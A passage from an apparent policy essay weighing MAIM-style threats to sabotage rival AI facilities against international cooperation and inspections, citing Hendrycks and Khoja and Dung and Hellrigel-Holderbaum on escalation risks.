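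AI deterrence would leave the nuclear threat in place, so the choice is between threatening cities alone and threatening both cities and AI facilities. MAIM could still be the better choice if it prevented a rival from escaping mutual assured destruction or prevented people from losing control of an AI. But defenders who argue that MAIM would make cities safer must also weigh the danger that sabotage would create.

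*Against racing to AGI* gives the example of a government that wrongly believes its rival is training the most advanced AI so far at a particular data centre and fires missiles at it. An uncontrolled race would also make nuclear war more likely, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot determine which danger is greater. They prefer international cooperation, including limited inspections, because it is less likely to lead to military escalation.

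The threat would be hard to justify if cooperation could achieve the same result, since a government should not endanger people unnecessarily. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop cheating. That may be true, but it supports making the threat alongside an offer to cooperate. A state that proposed limits, accepted them for its own projects and reserved sabotage for violations would have a much better case than one that threatened its rival while racing ahead.
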